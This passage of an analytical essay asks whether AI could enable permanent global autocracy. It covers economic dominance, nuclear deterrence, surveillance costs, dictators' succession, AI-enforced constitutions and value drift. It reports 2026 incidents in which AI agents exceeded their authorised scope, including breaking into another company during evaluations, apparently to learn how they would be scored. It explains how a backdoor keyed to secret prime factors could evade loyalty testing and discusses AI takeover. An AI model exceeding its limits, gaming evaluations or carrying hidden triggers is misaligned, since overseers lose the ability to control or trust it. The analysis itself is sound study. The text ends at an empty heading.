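A country might gain a decisive advantage through growth alone, without attacking anybody. Today a bigger economy does not grow faster merely because it is bigger. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could use its output to build more workers, who would produce more output, and growth might keep speeding up. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

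*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. Suppose a leader starts with twice its rival's output and grows at 4 per cent a year, while the rival grows at 2 per cent. After 20 years the leader is six times as big, and after 24 years it is 26 times as big. In the twenty-fifth year the equation gives an infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period before some resource runs out.

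Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if every country had AGI, the others could trade together and outgrow it. To stay ahead of them combined, the leading country would need more than half of world output. Forethought considers that possible, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable change would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

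Such a leader would also have to stop other countries from copying its technology, which is probably the hardest part. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside any one country, so the leading country's AI companies would make more money by selling their services abroad. If an American AI taught a German factory to build better robots, Germany would have those robots. The government would have to ban many profitable sales, stop spies, and keep foreigners from buying a robot and taking it apart. Forethought thinks that a democracy would find this difficult, but that a small group that had seized power and controlled the economy through obedient AI might manage it. A dictator would therefore have an advantage in the race if he started with a large enough lead.

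Growth may never accelerate that much. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a sceptic points out that American growth stayed at around 2 per cent a year for more than a century, despite electricity, modern chemistry and computers. A RAND simulation of 2025 to 2045 suggests that adopting AI agents could raise growth by 3.8 percentage points. If the United States alone got that increase, it would take about 29 years to go from a quarter of world output to half, which would give other countries plenty of time to copy it.

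### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

Even a rich state with better weapons cannot dominate a rival that could destroy its cities. To be safe, it would have to destroy nearly all of the rival's nuclear missiles in a surprise attack and shoot down any that survived.

AI might make it more feasible to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons by helping to find them. States protect their missiles by hiding them in submarines and moving them around on lorries. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that accurate missiles and better sensors have already made nuclear arsenals more vulnerable than most people assume. AI could combine satellite pictures, radar and underwater sound much faster than human analysts.

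The attacker would need almost perfect results. Suppose the rival has 100 launchers with one missile each, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying any given launcher. If the chances are independent, it has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. Even with a missile defence that stopped nine out of ten of the remaining missiles, the attacker would still have about a one in ten chance of losing at least one city.

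Present defences are much weaker than this. In 2025 the United States had 44 interceptors designed to protect its territory from intercontinental missiles, while Russia had about 1,700 warheads ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers.

The defender can also use AI, which Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) may be as useful for deception as for detection. A state could build decoy lorries, create false signals, or learn which patterns an enemy's software looks for and imitate them. The attacker could not rehearse the whole operation, and one trick that worked against its tracking system might hide every launcher at once.

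A very large economic lead could weaken nuclear deterrence. A state a hundred times richer than its rival might eventually afford thousands of interceptors and fill the oceans with sensors. It might also attack the rival's command network so that the order to retaliate never arrived. Deterrence would probably hold against a state only a few months ahead, but it might gradually fail against one whose economy had outgrown all others. The weaker state would have a strong reason to act before deterrence failed.

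### Whether rivals would strike first

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. A rival might start with spying and covert cyberattacks, then move on to damaging power stations or bombing data centres. States that expect this response should have nothing to gain by racing ahead.

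This works only if rivals notice the project in time and believe that waiting would be worse than attacking. Satellites can easily spot a large data centre, but they can't show whether its software has just become much better at AI research. A leader could also put its computers underground or spread them among many sites. If progress took only weeks, the chance to act might pass while a rival government was still arguing about the evidence.

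States have often hesitated in similar situations. The United States let the Soviet Union build a bomb, and in the early 1960s it considered attacking China's nuclear programme but decided against it. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Saddam responded by expanding a secret weapons programme. But in all these cases, the new nuclear power was expected to join a balance of power. A state that expected to lose its independence permanently would have more reason to take a risk.

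Sabotage might delay the state leading the AI race without deciding who wins. It could also start a war, and a government might conclude after an attack on a data centre that it had to win the race to be safe.

### How a dominant institution could keep its position

In their Forethought report, Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant state with no serious rival left could keep its position with fairly few resources. It would have to prevent weapons of mass destruction and rival institutions, and stop people from leaving for space without permission. Some of these threats would be much easier to detect than others. Nobody can hide the launch of a large rocket, and a rival army would need factories, fuel and many machines. But a dangerous virus might need only a small laboratory and a few skilled people, so preventing biological weapons could require much more intrusive surveillance.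 Finnveden and colleagues argue that any civilisation that wanted to survive would have to deal with such weapons, whether or not it was trying to lock anything in.

The most extreme option is to have an AI watch every person all the time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips that could probably match a human brain's computing power. At that price, watching eight billion people for a year would have cost about $700 trillion, roughly seven times the world's output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. After ten years at the faster rate, the cost would be about $2.3 trillion, roughly 2 per cent of the world's 2022 output. At the slower rate it would be about $117 trillion, still more than that year's output. Constant surveillance of everybody becomes cheap only if the price of computing keeps falling very quickly or AGI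 makes the world much richer. Watching only the people and places that matter most would cost far less.

The institution would also have to watch other AI systems. It might not understand what a system more capable than its own was doing, so it would have to keep the best AI for itself, perhaps by banning anything better. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity. If one set of systems ran the whole world, a single successful attack could do damage that would be impossible in a world with many separate governments.

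Natural disasters would be a smaller problem. Toby Ord estimated the risk that one will destroy civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilisation that did nothing to protect itself would have an even chance of lasting nearly 700,000 years. The main global danger from asteroids and volcanoes is dust that blocks the sun and kills crops. An AI-run institution could withstand this better, because machines don't need food and could run on nuclear power.

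### Several autocracies at once

Lock-in does not require a single winner. Five autocracies could divide up the world, each with an automated army, loyal AI officials and enough nuclear weapons to deter the others. They would still compete, but the competition would no longer help their subjects much. Earlier rulers sometimes had to educate their people and give them some freedom in order to keep up with other countries. A ruler with AGI could keep up by improving his machines instead. And if all five countries were equally repressive, none would make the others look bad by comparison.

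The five rulers might also help one another. In 1849 Tsar Nicholas I of Russia sent nearly 200,000 soldiers to help the Austrian emperor crush a revolution in Hungary, because he did not want revolution to spread. Rulers with AGI could share lists of dissidents, send refugees back, and lend one another drones.

The five would have trouble trusting one another, because any three could combine against the other two, and two of those three could then turn on the third. Forethought gives this as a reason a bloc of countries might hesitate to outgrow everyone else, since each member could be the next victim. Fear of setting that precedent might lead all five to protect the weakest, but it would not restrain a ruler who thought he could win the whole contest.

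AI might solve the problem of trust. The Forethought lock-in report suggests that powers with different goals could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise, then give those systems the weapons to enforce it. Five dictators could use this method to guarantee one another's borders permanently. But if the enforcer became strong enough to overrule all five on any important question, it would be the only agency at the top and therefore a singleton, which the dictators had wanted to avoid.

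Without such an enforcer, many things could upset the arrangement. A false alarm could start a nuclear war. One country could discover a better form of AI and begin to outgrow the rest. Countries might also compete for resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth and the rest is unclaimed. A small early lead in space could eventually matter more than any advantage on Earth.

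One of the regimes could also collapse from within. If each of the five independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of falling in any year, there would be a 39 per cent chance that at least one would fall within a century, compared with about 10 per cent for a single world regime with the same yearly risk. After 1,000 years, at least one of the five would almost certainly have fallen, but there would be a 90 per cent chance that at least one was still standing. Dividing the world among several autocracies therefore makes it more likely that at least some people stay under the same rulers, even though it is less likely that everyone does.

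A fallen regime would not necessarily give way to a free country, and if it did, the other four regimes might invade that country. If the invasion failed, the people living under those four regimes would have somewhere to escape to and a different society to compare with their own.

Agreements between rulers can also weaken as their interests change. Russian troops saved Franz Joseph's throne in Austria, and five years later, when Russia was fighting Britain and France in the Crimean War, Tsar Nicholas I expected his support. Franz Joseph instead sided with Britain and France and threatened to join the war against Russia.

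## Succession, changing values and the loyalty of machines

A ruler who had defeated every rival would still grow old. His successor might want something different, and so might the ruler himself after enough years in power. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, lists failed succession plans alongside war and resistance as the usual causes of a totalitarian state's fall. AI might help a ruler by speeding up medical research until he no longer aged, or by taking over from him and continuing to pursue his aims.

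### How Soviet and Chinese rule softened

According to Finnveden and colleagues' Forethought paper on lock-in, Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. In a 2005 preview of his argument on Econlib, he calls succession "the key to longevity" for a totalitarian state. He considers anything that helps solve the problem of succession a great technological danger.

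Stalin died in March 1953. Within a month his colleagues announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners from the labour camps, most of them ordinary criminals. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed him, denounced Stalin's crimes at a party congress in 1956. The next year several of Stalin's oldest associates tried to remove Khrushchev and failed. Stalin would probably have had them shot, but Khrushchev sent their best-known member, Vyacheslav Molotov, to Mongolia as ambassador. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964 and gave him a pension.

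Mao tried three times to find a successor who would continue his revolution. He turned on the first, Liu Shaoqi, who died in detention in 1969. The second, Lin Biao, died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing the country. The third, Hua Guofeng, promised to uphold whatever Mao had decided. But Mao died in 1976, and within two years Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, had taken control from Hua. Within a few more years, most Chinese peasants were farming for their own households again.

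Party rule survived the successions that brought Khrushchev and Deng to power. Khrushchev sent tanks into Budapest in 1956, and Deng sent them into Beijing in 1989. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found in *When Dictators Die* (2016) that a regime nearly always survives when its leader dies in office of natural causes.

A contributor to *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, an Econlib book-club discussion, offers one explanation for the milder successors. A dictator removes everyone nearly as ruthless as he is on his way to power, then watches for anyone else who might be, so nobody of that kind is left when he dies. Caplan wrote on Econlib that Gorbachev's whole generation of leaders was too half-hearted to keep power.

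The survivors may also have wanted to protect themselves. Khrushchev had been willing to take part in Stalin's purges, but he and his colleagues had all lived in fear of arrest and had good reason to stop killing one another.

North Korea has had two successions without softening much. The book-club contributor suggested that a ruling family can pick an heir as brutal as his father, because the father does not have to treat his son as a rival. Another participant doubted that choosing from one family really selects for effective brutality. Even a carefully groomed heir may not rule like his predecessor. Francisco Franco, the dictator of Spain, supervised the education of Juan Carlos from boyhood and named him as his successor in 1969. Franco died in 1975, and the new king helped Spain hold free elections in June 1977.

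### Sandberg's estimate

In the interview *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that ageing mattered so much. He had used databases of political leaders to estimate how a ruler's age affects his chance of losing power in a given year, then calculated how long authoritarian leaders would last if they didn't age. Their average time in power would rise by only four years, from roughly 12 to 16.

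According to Sandberg, a new dictator is in great danger because he still has many enemies around him. The danger falls as he gets rid of them, stays fairly low for some time, and then slowly rises, partly because he is ageing. Few dictators stay in power until they are too old to rule, since the men around them usually remove them first. Sandberg described his work as "a little statistical model", and Finnveden and colleagues still listed the results as unpublished in 2023, so the exact figure may not be reliable.

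Sandberg and Caplan can both be right, because an effect that is small on average can be very large for a few rulers. Suppose 90 of 100 dictators fall to their rivals after an average of ten years, and the other ten die in office after 30. Now suppose those ten stop ageing and rule for 40 more years.

| | 90 who fall to rivals | 10 who would die in office | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ageing | 10 years | 30 years | 12 years |
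| Without ageing | 10 years | 70 years | 16 years |

The average rule would lengthen by the four years Sandberg found even if only one dictator in 100 ruled for an extra 400 years and the rest gained nothing. Stalin and Mao were among the few dictators who beat their rivals and died in office, and a would-be world dictator would probably be one of them too.

Another difference is that Sandberg counts years in office, while Caplan is interested in what changes when a ruler leaves. A dictator who dies at 74 may lose only a few years of power, but his successor may still reverse most of his policies.

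Sandberg's four-year estimate also depends on the other threats to a dictator. Suppose a man comes to power at 45, would die of old age at 80, and has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing power for some other reason. Abolishing ageing would extend his expected rule by a little over three years, because a coup or revolt would probably remove him anyway. If AI had already cut the other risks to 0.1 per cent a year, the gain would be more than 900 years. Sandberg's estimate applies where generals can still overthrow their leader, so it offers little reassurance if AI prevents coups.

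Caplan put the chance that an ageless Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80 per cent, Wiblin and Harris report. To have an 80 per cent chance of lasting from 1953 to 2018, Stalin would have needed a yearly risk of losing power of about one in 300. His chance would have been less than 4 per cent at the yearly risk of 5 per cent that Geddes and colleagues found for monarchs. In 1953 Stalin was much more secure than most monarchs, but for Caplan's figure to be right, he would have had to be about 15 times as secure for 65 years, while repeatedly replacing the men who might kill him.

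Ageing may matter more now than it once did. Dictators' average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55, according to Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*. Nyrup considers medical advances as one possible explanation. Sandberg's remedy for leaders who never grow old is term limits, which work only where somebody can enforce them. China abolished its limit on presidential terms in March 2018, days before Xi Jinping began a second term that would otherwise have been his last.

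### Copied rulers and designed subjects

William MacAskill describes a more extreme way to avoid succession in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). If Stalin had been able to copy his mind into a computer in the 1950s, or to train an AGI that closely imitated him, he could have staffed the Politburo, the police and the army entirely with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsider interfered.

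But copies of a person can want incompatible things. Finnveden and colleagues point out that many human goals refer to the person who has them, so each copy would pursue its own happiness. The problem seems especially serious with copies of Stalin, because each would want to be in charge and would suspect the others of plotting, with good reason, since they would think as it did. A ruler seeking a dependable government would do better with machines that cared about his success and had no ambitions of their own.

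A machine of that kind would also be a safer heir than a human, because an aligned AI would not try to take power early. If it were not aligned, the ruler would have given his most capable rival the means to replace him.

The ruler's subjects also change, because each generation grows up with somewhat different values from its parents. Karnofsky considers this turnover quite a big source of change in societies so far. It would slow or stop if people stopped ageing and had few children. He also imagines a society of people who exist only as software, inside a virtual world that resets itself whenever anything important changes.

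MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems with preferences chosen by their designers, and thinks parents or governments may eventually be able to choose human children's preferences too. A dictator could then fill his state with subjects who sincerely approved of him and had no dissent to hide through preference falsification. He wouldn't need to watch people he knew would never rebel, so MacAskill argues that a world dictatorship after AGI might not be totalitarian.

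People might also make their own values permanent. A zealot could alter his mind so that no evidence would ever shake his faith, and a party member could do the same to prove his loyalty. MacAskill gives the example of someone who chooses to make himself permanently want to obey a religious teacher. He would then have no reason to undo the change. A ruler who feared that he would soften with age could alter his own mind in the same way.

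### How a machine could preserve a ruler's aims

Most dictators who wanted to influence the distant future could leave only children, followers and written instructions. Written instructions don't cover situations their writers did not foresee. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a moral problem created by modern technology, and they did not record enough of their views for anyone to work out what they would have said.

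Finnveden and colleagues think AGI would make it possible to store a mind that can answer such questions. It might be a copy of the ruler's own mind, but they think it would more probably be an AI that had questioned him at length about difficult cases and had a large archive of what he had said and done. A later government could describe a new situation to it and ask what he would have wanted.

MacAskill describes how a world government could use this method to enforce a constitution forever. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, then give it enough power over the army and police to do so. The government would keep copies of the system in several places and occasionally load the original version to check that the working versions' goals had not changed as they learned. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton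 what the American constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

The first requirement is that the stored mind does not decay, and this is the strongest part of the case. A computer stores a mind as a long string of ones and zeros. If it keeps three copies of each digit and a stray particle flips one, the computer can correct that copy to match the other two. Better codes achieve the same reliability with much less extra storage. The method also works for long calculations, if separate machines repeat each step and pass on the most common answer. To keep the overall chance of an error constant, the number of repetitions of each step has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion would only double it.

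A government could try the same approach with judgements. Suppose each copy of the AI misreads the ruler's wishes in 1 per cent of cases, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two err in the same case. If *p* is the chance that one copy errs, the chance of this is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or about 0.03 per cent when *p* is 0.01. With more copies, this chance falls very quickly.

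| Copies voting | Chance that the majority errs | Roughly one case in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 3,400 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 100,000 |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 3 million |

### When every copy makes the same mistake

This calculation fails if the copies make mistakes in the same cases. Suppose that one case in 1,000 misleads every copy, and that each copy errs independently in another 0.9 per cent of cases. A majority of five would then be wrong about 0.1 per cent of the time, a hundred times as often as in the table, and even a million copies would hardly lower that rate.

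Shared mistakes are likely because the voters are copies. Identical programs given the same question will normally return the same answer, so counting their answers adds nothing. Suppose a founder orders an AI to obey the party leadership, and a century later the party splits into two halves that both claim to be the leadership. If the founder's instructions tend to favour the wrong half, all the copies will probably choose it.

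An enemy could make this much worse by finding a message that confuses one copy and sending it to all of them at once. The 1 per cent figure would then be irrelevant, because it describes only ordinary cases.

Finnveden and colleagues consider it fair to assume that small hardware faults are independent, but not larger disturbances, such as a meteor that destroys a whole computer. To make the copies' judgements more independent, they suggest giving the copies different backgrounds and telling them the facts in different orders. Some copies could also advise on how to brief the others. These measures would help with mistakes caused by how the case was presented, but not with mistakes caused by the training that all the copies share. An institution could train several AI systems separately, but they might then understand the founder differently from the start.

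### Whether a system can learn without changing its values

Value drift is gradual, unintended change in an AI's values. Digital error correction cannot rule this out, because it ensures only that a computer runs a program correctly, and an AI could correctly process ten years of new experience and still end up with different values.

People's values change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Finnveden and colleagues think designers could remove or reduce some of these causes in an AI. But any system that runs a state has to keep learning, and its goals may not be separate from the rest of what it knows, so learning could change them. Human values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, all of which experience can alter. The meaning of the concepts in a goal can also change. An AI ordered to keep power with the founder's descendants might one day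 have to decide whether a computer copy of his grandson is a descendant.

Finnveden and colleagues propose several precautions. An institution could frequently return its AI systems to an earlier, thoroughly tested state. For jobs that require long experience, such as engineering, it could have less experienced copies supervise the expert and approve each new design. For important decisions, it could start fresh copies of the original and give them only the facts they need.

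Suppose a founder banned all foreign religions, and 300 years later his government must rule on a popular movement that is partly a philosophy and partly a form of worship. The government briefs half the fresh copies of its AI on the movement's rituals first and the other half on its ideas first. If all the copies reach the same verdict, the order of the facts didn't matter. If they disagree, the government knows that the founder's wishes don't settle the case. It could then choose whatever seemed safe, such as banning the movement anyway, and keep its other AI systems from considering the question.

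Drift is hard to distinguish from learning. A copy that studied the country's history might conclude that the founder's policies had defeated his own purposes, and recommend abandoning them. An ignorant copy would regard this as betrayal, but the founder might have agreed with the better-informed one. Giving ignorant copies a veto protects the founder's policies but may undermine the purposes he meant them to serve.

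The surest way for an institution to keep its values is to stop questioning them. According to Finnveden and colleagues, even an incoherent set of values could last if the institution prevented progress in philosophy. If that were not enough, it could also halt technological and social change, so that its systems never faced a situation the founder hadn't considered. They add that careful reflection might lead almost all thoughtful institutions to similar conclusions. In that case, only institutions that refused to reflect could keep their original values.

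New inventions can also change which values succeed. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread. These effects would end if society discovered every important technology. Finnveden and colleagues think a coalition with overwhelming power and enough aligned AI could probably withstand them even before then, since no invention would help a small faction enough to overthrow it.

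Stagnation weakens a regime, as Japan's rulers learned when the American fleet arrived in 1853. A world dictator would face no foreign fleet, but he could still face a disease or a technical failure that his scientists no longer knew how to handle. If several autocracies shared the world, one that froze its research would probably lose to one that did not. Competition among them could also change which values prevail, as in the race to colonise space that worried Bostrom. Karnofsky describes a future in which ambitious and aggressive beings come to populate most of the galaxy.

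### Whether a ruler could align his machines at all

All of these methods preserve whatever goals a system has, so a ruler who started with a system whose goals were slightly wrong would preserve the mistake. Nobody yet knows how to align very capable AI reliably. Finnveden and colleagues nevertheless think that someone who only wanted lock-in would face a relatively easy version of the problem, because human-level systems would be enough. He might also tolerate small differences from his own values, especially if the alternative was to trust a long line of human successors. And if he was already dominant, he could ban competing AI systems, so his own could be slow, expensive and easy to inspect.

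The last of these advantages comes only after the ruler has won. While he is still competing with other states, he has to use AI about as capable as theirs. He may not have ten years to study it before he puts it in charge of an army, so he has to take his greatest risk with alignment during this period, when he knows least about it.

A dictator could at least test an AI more thoroughly than he could test any human official. If he had a digital copy of a general's mind, he could hold thousands of separate conversations with it, put it through invented crises and coups, and look for signs of lying in its simulated brain. An AI might be harder to understand than a general, but he could test it in the same way. Finnveden and colleagues suggest testers might even alter a system's beliefs so that it was convinced it was no longer being tested.

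Some disloyalty could survive all of this. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from a large enough product is practically impossible. A plotter who knew the factors of such a number could train a system to obey him when he revealed them. The ruler's testers could not produce the factors, so the system would pass every test they set. They would have to find the hidden instruction by examining the system's internal workings, or supervise it closely whenever it received a kind of input they had never tested.

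Developers lost control of their own systems several times in 2026. OpenAI found that a large group of its agents had probably broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests the company had misconfigured. Later in the year, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a model that, in internal tests, did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

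These cases are good evidence that alignment was still unsolved in 2026, even at companies with expert staff and strong commercial reasons to avoid such accidents. A dictator who seized the same systems would have had the same difficulty. An agent that ignores the limits of a test might also exceed a ruler's orders, for example by arresting a loyal general or attacking a country the ruler wanted to leave alone.

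The incidents are weaker evidence about agents' goals. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation would score them. That is far from a plan to seize power, but it suggests that the agents had a goal their developers did not intend. The public record contains only the cases that somebody noticed, and no one can extrapolate from them to AGI. Developers may learn from the failures and build systems that stay within their limits, or more capable systems may become better at hiding what they do.

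A failure of alignment might not prevent permanent rule. Finnveden and colleagues think that if people kept building more capable AI systems without learning to control them, those systems would probably end up ruling the world. The dictator would lose power along with everybody else. Such an AI could be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and could use resets, votes and copies to preserve its own goals instead of the dictator's. A ruler might notice the danger in time and keep people in the important jobs, but he would still depend on officials who could die, disobey or change their minds.

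### Whether large institutions decay from within

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that large institutions can keep working well for very long. He compares them to large computer programs, which get harder to change each time programmers adapt them to new conditions, until writing a new program takes less work than changing the old one. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy run by computer copies of human minds, Hanson expects the copies to become less flexible with experience, so that employers retire them and train new ones.

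When old firms decay, new firms take their customers. Hanson has warned that a world government could decay with no competitor to replace it. This worry differs from value drift, because the government could become too convoluted to carry out its founder's wishes even if every official remained perfectly loyal to him.

Frequent resets would deal with part of Hanson's objection, since a fresh copy of an AI has none of the old one's habits. But they would not simplify the laws, databases and agreements that thousands of such systems had built up among themselves. The institution could redesign itself from scratch every few centuries, but that would be another succession, because it would have to hand power to a new system and make sure the new system shared its goals.

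How badly an institution decays probably depends on how much it has to adapt. Programs become tangled because people keep changing them, and a regime that had halted progress would have fewer reasons to change. Decay, like bad planning, also might not bring the regime down, just as an old program often stays in use when nothing can replace it. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger against a regime that wants to grow, explore space and keep inventing than against one that is content to stagnate.

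### How confident the proponents are

Finnveden and colleagues call two parts of their argument solid: that AGI could preserve detailed information about values, and that a dominant institution could protect itself from disruption. They are less certain that an institution could align its AI systems and keep them aligned. They know of no specific, credible objection to complete stability, but say they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

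They are most confident that a society could remain stable for the first few million years on Earth. Over billions or trillions of years, a civilisation would also have to travel through space, and it might meet aliens or an unforeseen physical event. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they consider a probability of at least 20 per cent fairly robust.

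Like the rest of their argument, that figure concerns feasibility, and it covers a stable democracy as well as a stable dictatorship. It is also three researchers' judgement about technology that does not exist, so it deserves much less weight than a figure calculated from past cases.

MacAskill comes closer to a forecast. He expects about a third of the present uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the long-term future will be to be settled this century, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. But he says he is not confident that AGI-enforced institutions, immortal rulers or the other developments he describes will occur. Karnofsky, who finds lock-in plausible for similar reasons, presented it as a weak point in his wider argument about this century and wrote that he was far from confident in his thinking.

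## How a global autocracy could arise, and how likely it is

The arguments for lasting stability mostly concern a regime that already rules the world, which no government has come close to doing. According to 80,000 Hours, the British Empire, the largest in history, held about a quarter of the world's land and people at its peak. A modern autocrat might go further by winning a decisive lead in AI, taking over a state that already had one, capturing a global body that other people had created for safety, or joining forces with other autocrats. Each route requires him to have already escaped some of the limits on central control, but he could deal with the rest later.

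| Route | Limits he must already have escaped | Limits he could deal with later |
|---|---|---|
| Winning a decisive lead | Rival states, and any soldiers or engineers who could stop him using the lead | Hidden opposition, succession |
| Taking over the leading state | Soldiers and officials who could refuse to help him | Rival states, succession |
| Capturing a global body | Rival states, if they have given up the means to resist, and the body's own staff | Hidden opposition, succession |
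| Merging or colluding | Hidden opposition and disobedience inside each country | Rivalry between the rulers, succession |

The knowledge problem is missing from the table because an autocrat can leave most of his economy to markets.

### Winning a decisive lead

A state with a decisive lead might never have to fight for world power, because the threat of an attack could be enough to make its rivals hand over control of their most important systems. The result would be a singleton, but whether it was an autocracy would depend on who controlled the winning state and whom it ruled. In the 1930s, British voters could remove their government, but the more than 300 million people it ruled in British India could not. A democracy that won the lead could rule the rest of the world in the same way while staying democratic at home.

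A company would find this harder than a state would, because its own government could seize its data centres, arrest its directors or restrict who may use its models, as the American government did with Anthropic's in June 2026. A company would probably need to keep its lead secret or have powerful officials on its side.

Bryan Caplan doubted that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology would let one country or bloc subjugate the rest, as Bostrom had suggested it might. In his chapter on totalitarianism in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom and Cirkovic edited, Caplan wrote that modern communications made it highly implausible that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 within four months, which supports his view. But his argument would fail if AI accelerated research so much that a stolen design was obsolete before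 a rival could use it.

### Taking over a country that already leads

An autocrat could also take over a country that has already won the race. The Nazis gained a great deal of power just by taking control of Germany, whose industrial economy other people had built. A future dictator could gain a democracy's data centres, automated weapons and lead over its rivals, either through an AI-enabled coup or by winning an election and then dismantling the courts.

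The coup leader's main obstacle would be the people at home who could refuse to help him. Foreign governments might be a smaller obstacle, because they could have accepted the country's superiority while it was a democracy they trusted. Allies that had bought its AI systems and shared their intelligence with it would be badly exposed immediately after the coup. They would have the best chance of resisting if the coup happened while the country's lead was still small.

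80,000 Hours thinks totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the long-term future through a regime that entrenches itself in one very powerful country. The regime wouldn't have to invent the technology it used, because it could buy, copy or steal what it needed. It would not be a singleton, and might not try to rule the world, but it could oppress its people indefinitely and influence decisions about who owned what in space.

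### Autocracies that merge or collude

Caplan's chapter also considers a world divided between a few totalitarian states, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Officials would have no freer country to compare their own with, and each state would only have to keep up with other stagnant ones. If one fell so far behind that a neighbour could safely conquer it, the world would be closer to a single totalitarian government. Caplan thought secession was a greater danger to these regimes than conquest, because every new country might liberalise and make the others look bad.

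Autocrats find it hard to merge their states voluntarily, because only one of them can be in charge afterwards. In 1958 Syria's leaders agreed to unite their country with Gamal Abdel Nasser's Egypt. Egyptians soon dominated the new state, and in September 1961 Syrian officers staged a coup and withdrew Syria from the union. Rulers who gave up their independence would want an unbreakable guarantee. Jointly designed AI systems might provide one, if the rulers could trust the systems.

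Caplan thought any major move towards world government would happen democratically or not at all, and that the danger would come afterwards, if the new government decayed. In 2008 he described the European Union as perhaps halfway to a regional government. He suggested that if the EU traded freely within its borders but kept out foreign goods, other continents might form their own blocs, and over centuries the blocs might unite. So far the other blocs have remained much looser than the EU, and the United Kingdom left the EU in 2020.

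### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Fear could unite countries faster than trade. In 2019 Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most so far have been beneficial or a mixed blessing, but a black ball would be a technology that, by default, devastates the civilisation that discovers it. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people. According to his vulnerable world hypothesis, the urn contains at least one black ball. If people keep inventing things, they will eventually draw it, and devastation will then be extremely likely unless the world has become much better at policing individuals and coordinating states.

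In his best-known example, Bostrom imagines that physics allowed anybody to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and batteries. No government could keep those materials out of people's hands. A real nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes a large industrial effort to produce.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the EA Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, but Bostrom's argument needs only a few. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city regardless of the punishment, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide. The essay also questions the assumption that technology will keep developing. Bostrom supports discouraging especially dangerous research, but he considers a general halt unrealistic and thinks permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe.

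The danger could instead come from states. If a new weapon let whoever struck first destroy the enemy without suffering retaliation, two governments might each attack for fear of the other. Preventing this would require an authority above both governments that could ban the weapon and check that neither had kept it, since even perfect control over their own citizens would not protect them from each other. Stopping a deadly virus that anybody could make would require both control over citizens and an authority above states, because one country that refused to watch its laboratories would endanger all the others.

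To illustrate the policing this might take, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an officer can speak to the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. The software blurs intimate parts of the body, and people may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways a government might use the system.

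He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output. It might then save money overall by reducing ordinary crime. He does not claim that anyone could build it for that price now. Renting enough chips to match one human brain at the 2022 price of $10 an hour would cost about $88,000 a year, more than 600 times as much. To reach $140, the software would have to need much less computing power than a human brain, or chips would have to become much cheaper.

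Finding enough officers would be easier. If the software flagged one person in a hundred each day and each case took five minutes to check, a world of eight billion people would need about 830,000 officers. China already has more than twice that many police.

Some readers have mistaken the thought experiment for a recommendation. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, another essay on the EA Forum, called it Bostrom's plan. When a reader objected, the writer admitted some sloppy wording and agreed that Bostrom had only given one reason for surveillance and world government, without claiming that it outweighed the reasons against them. Bostrom himself warned that political progress could end if a pernicious ideology ever captured a world government.

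### Whether the cure is worse

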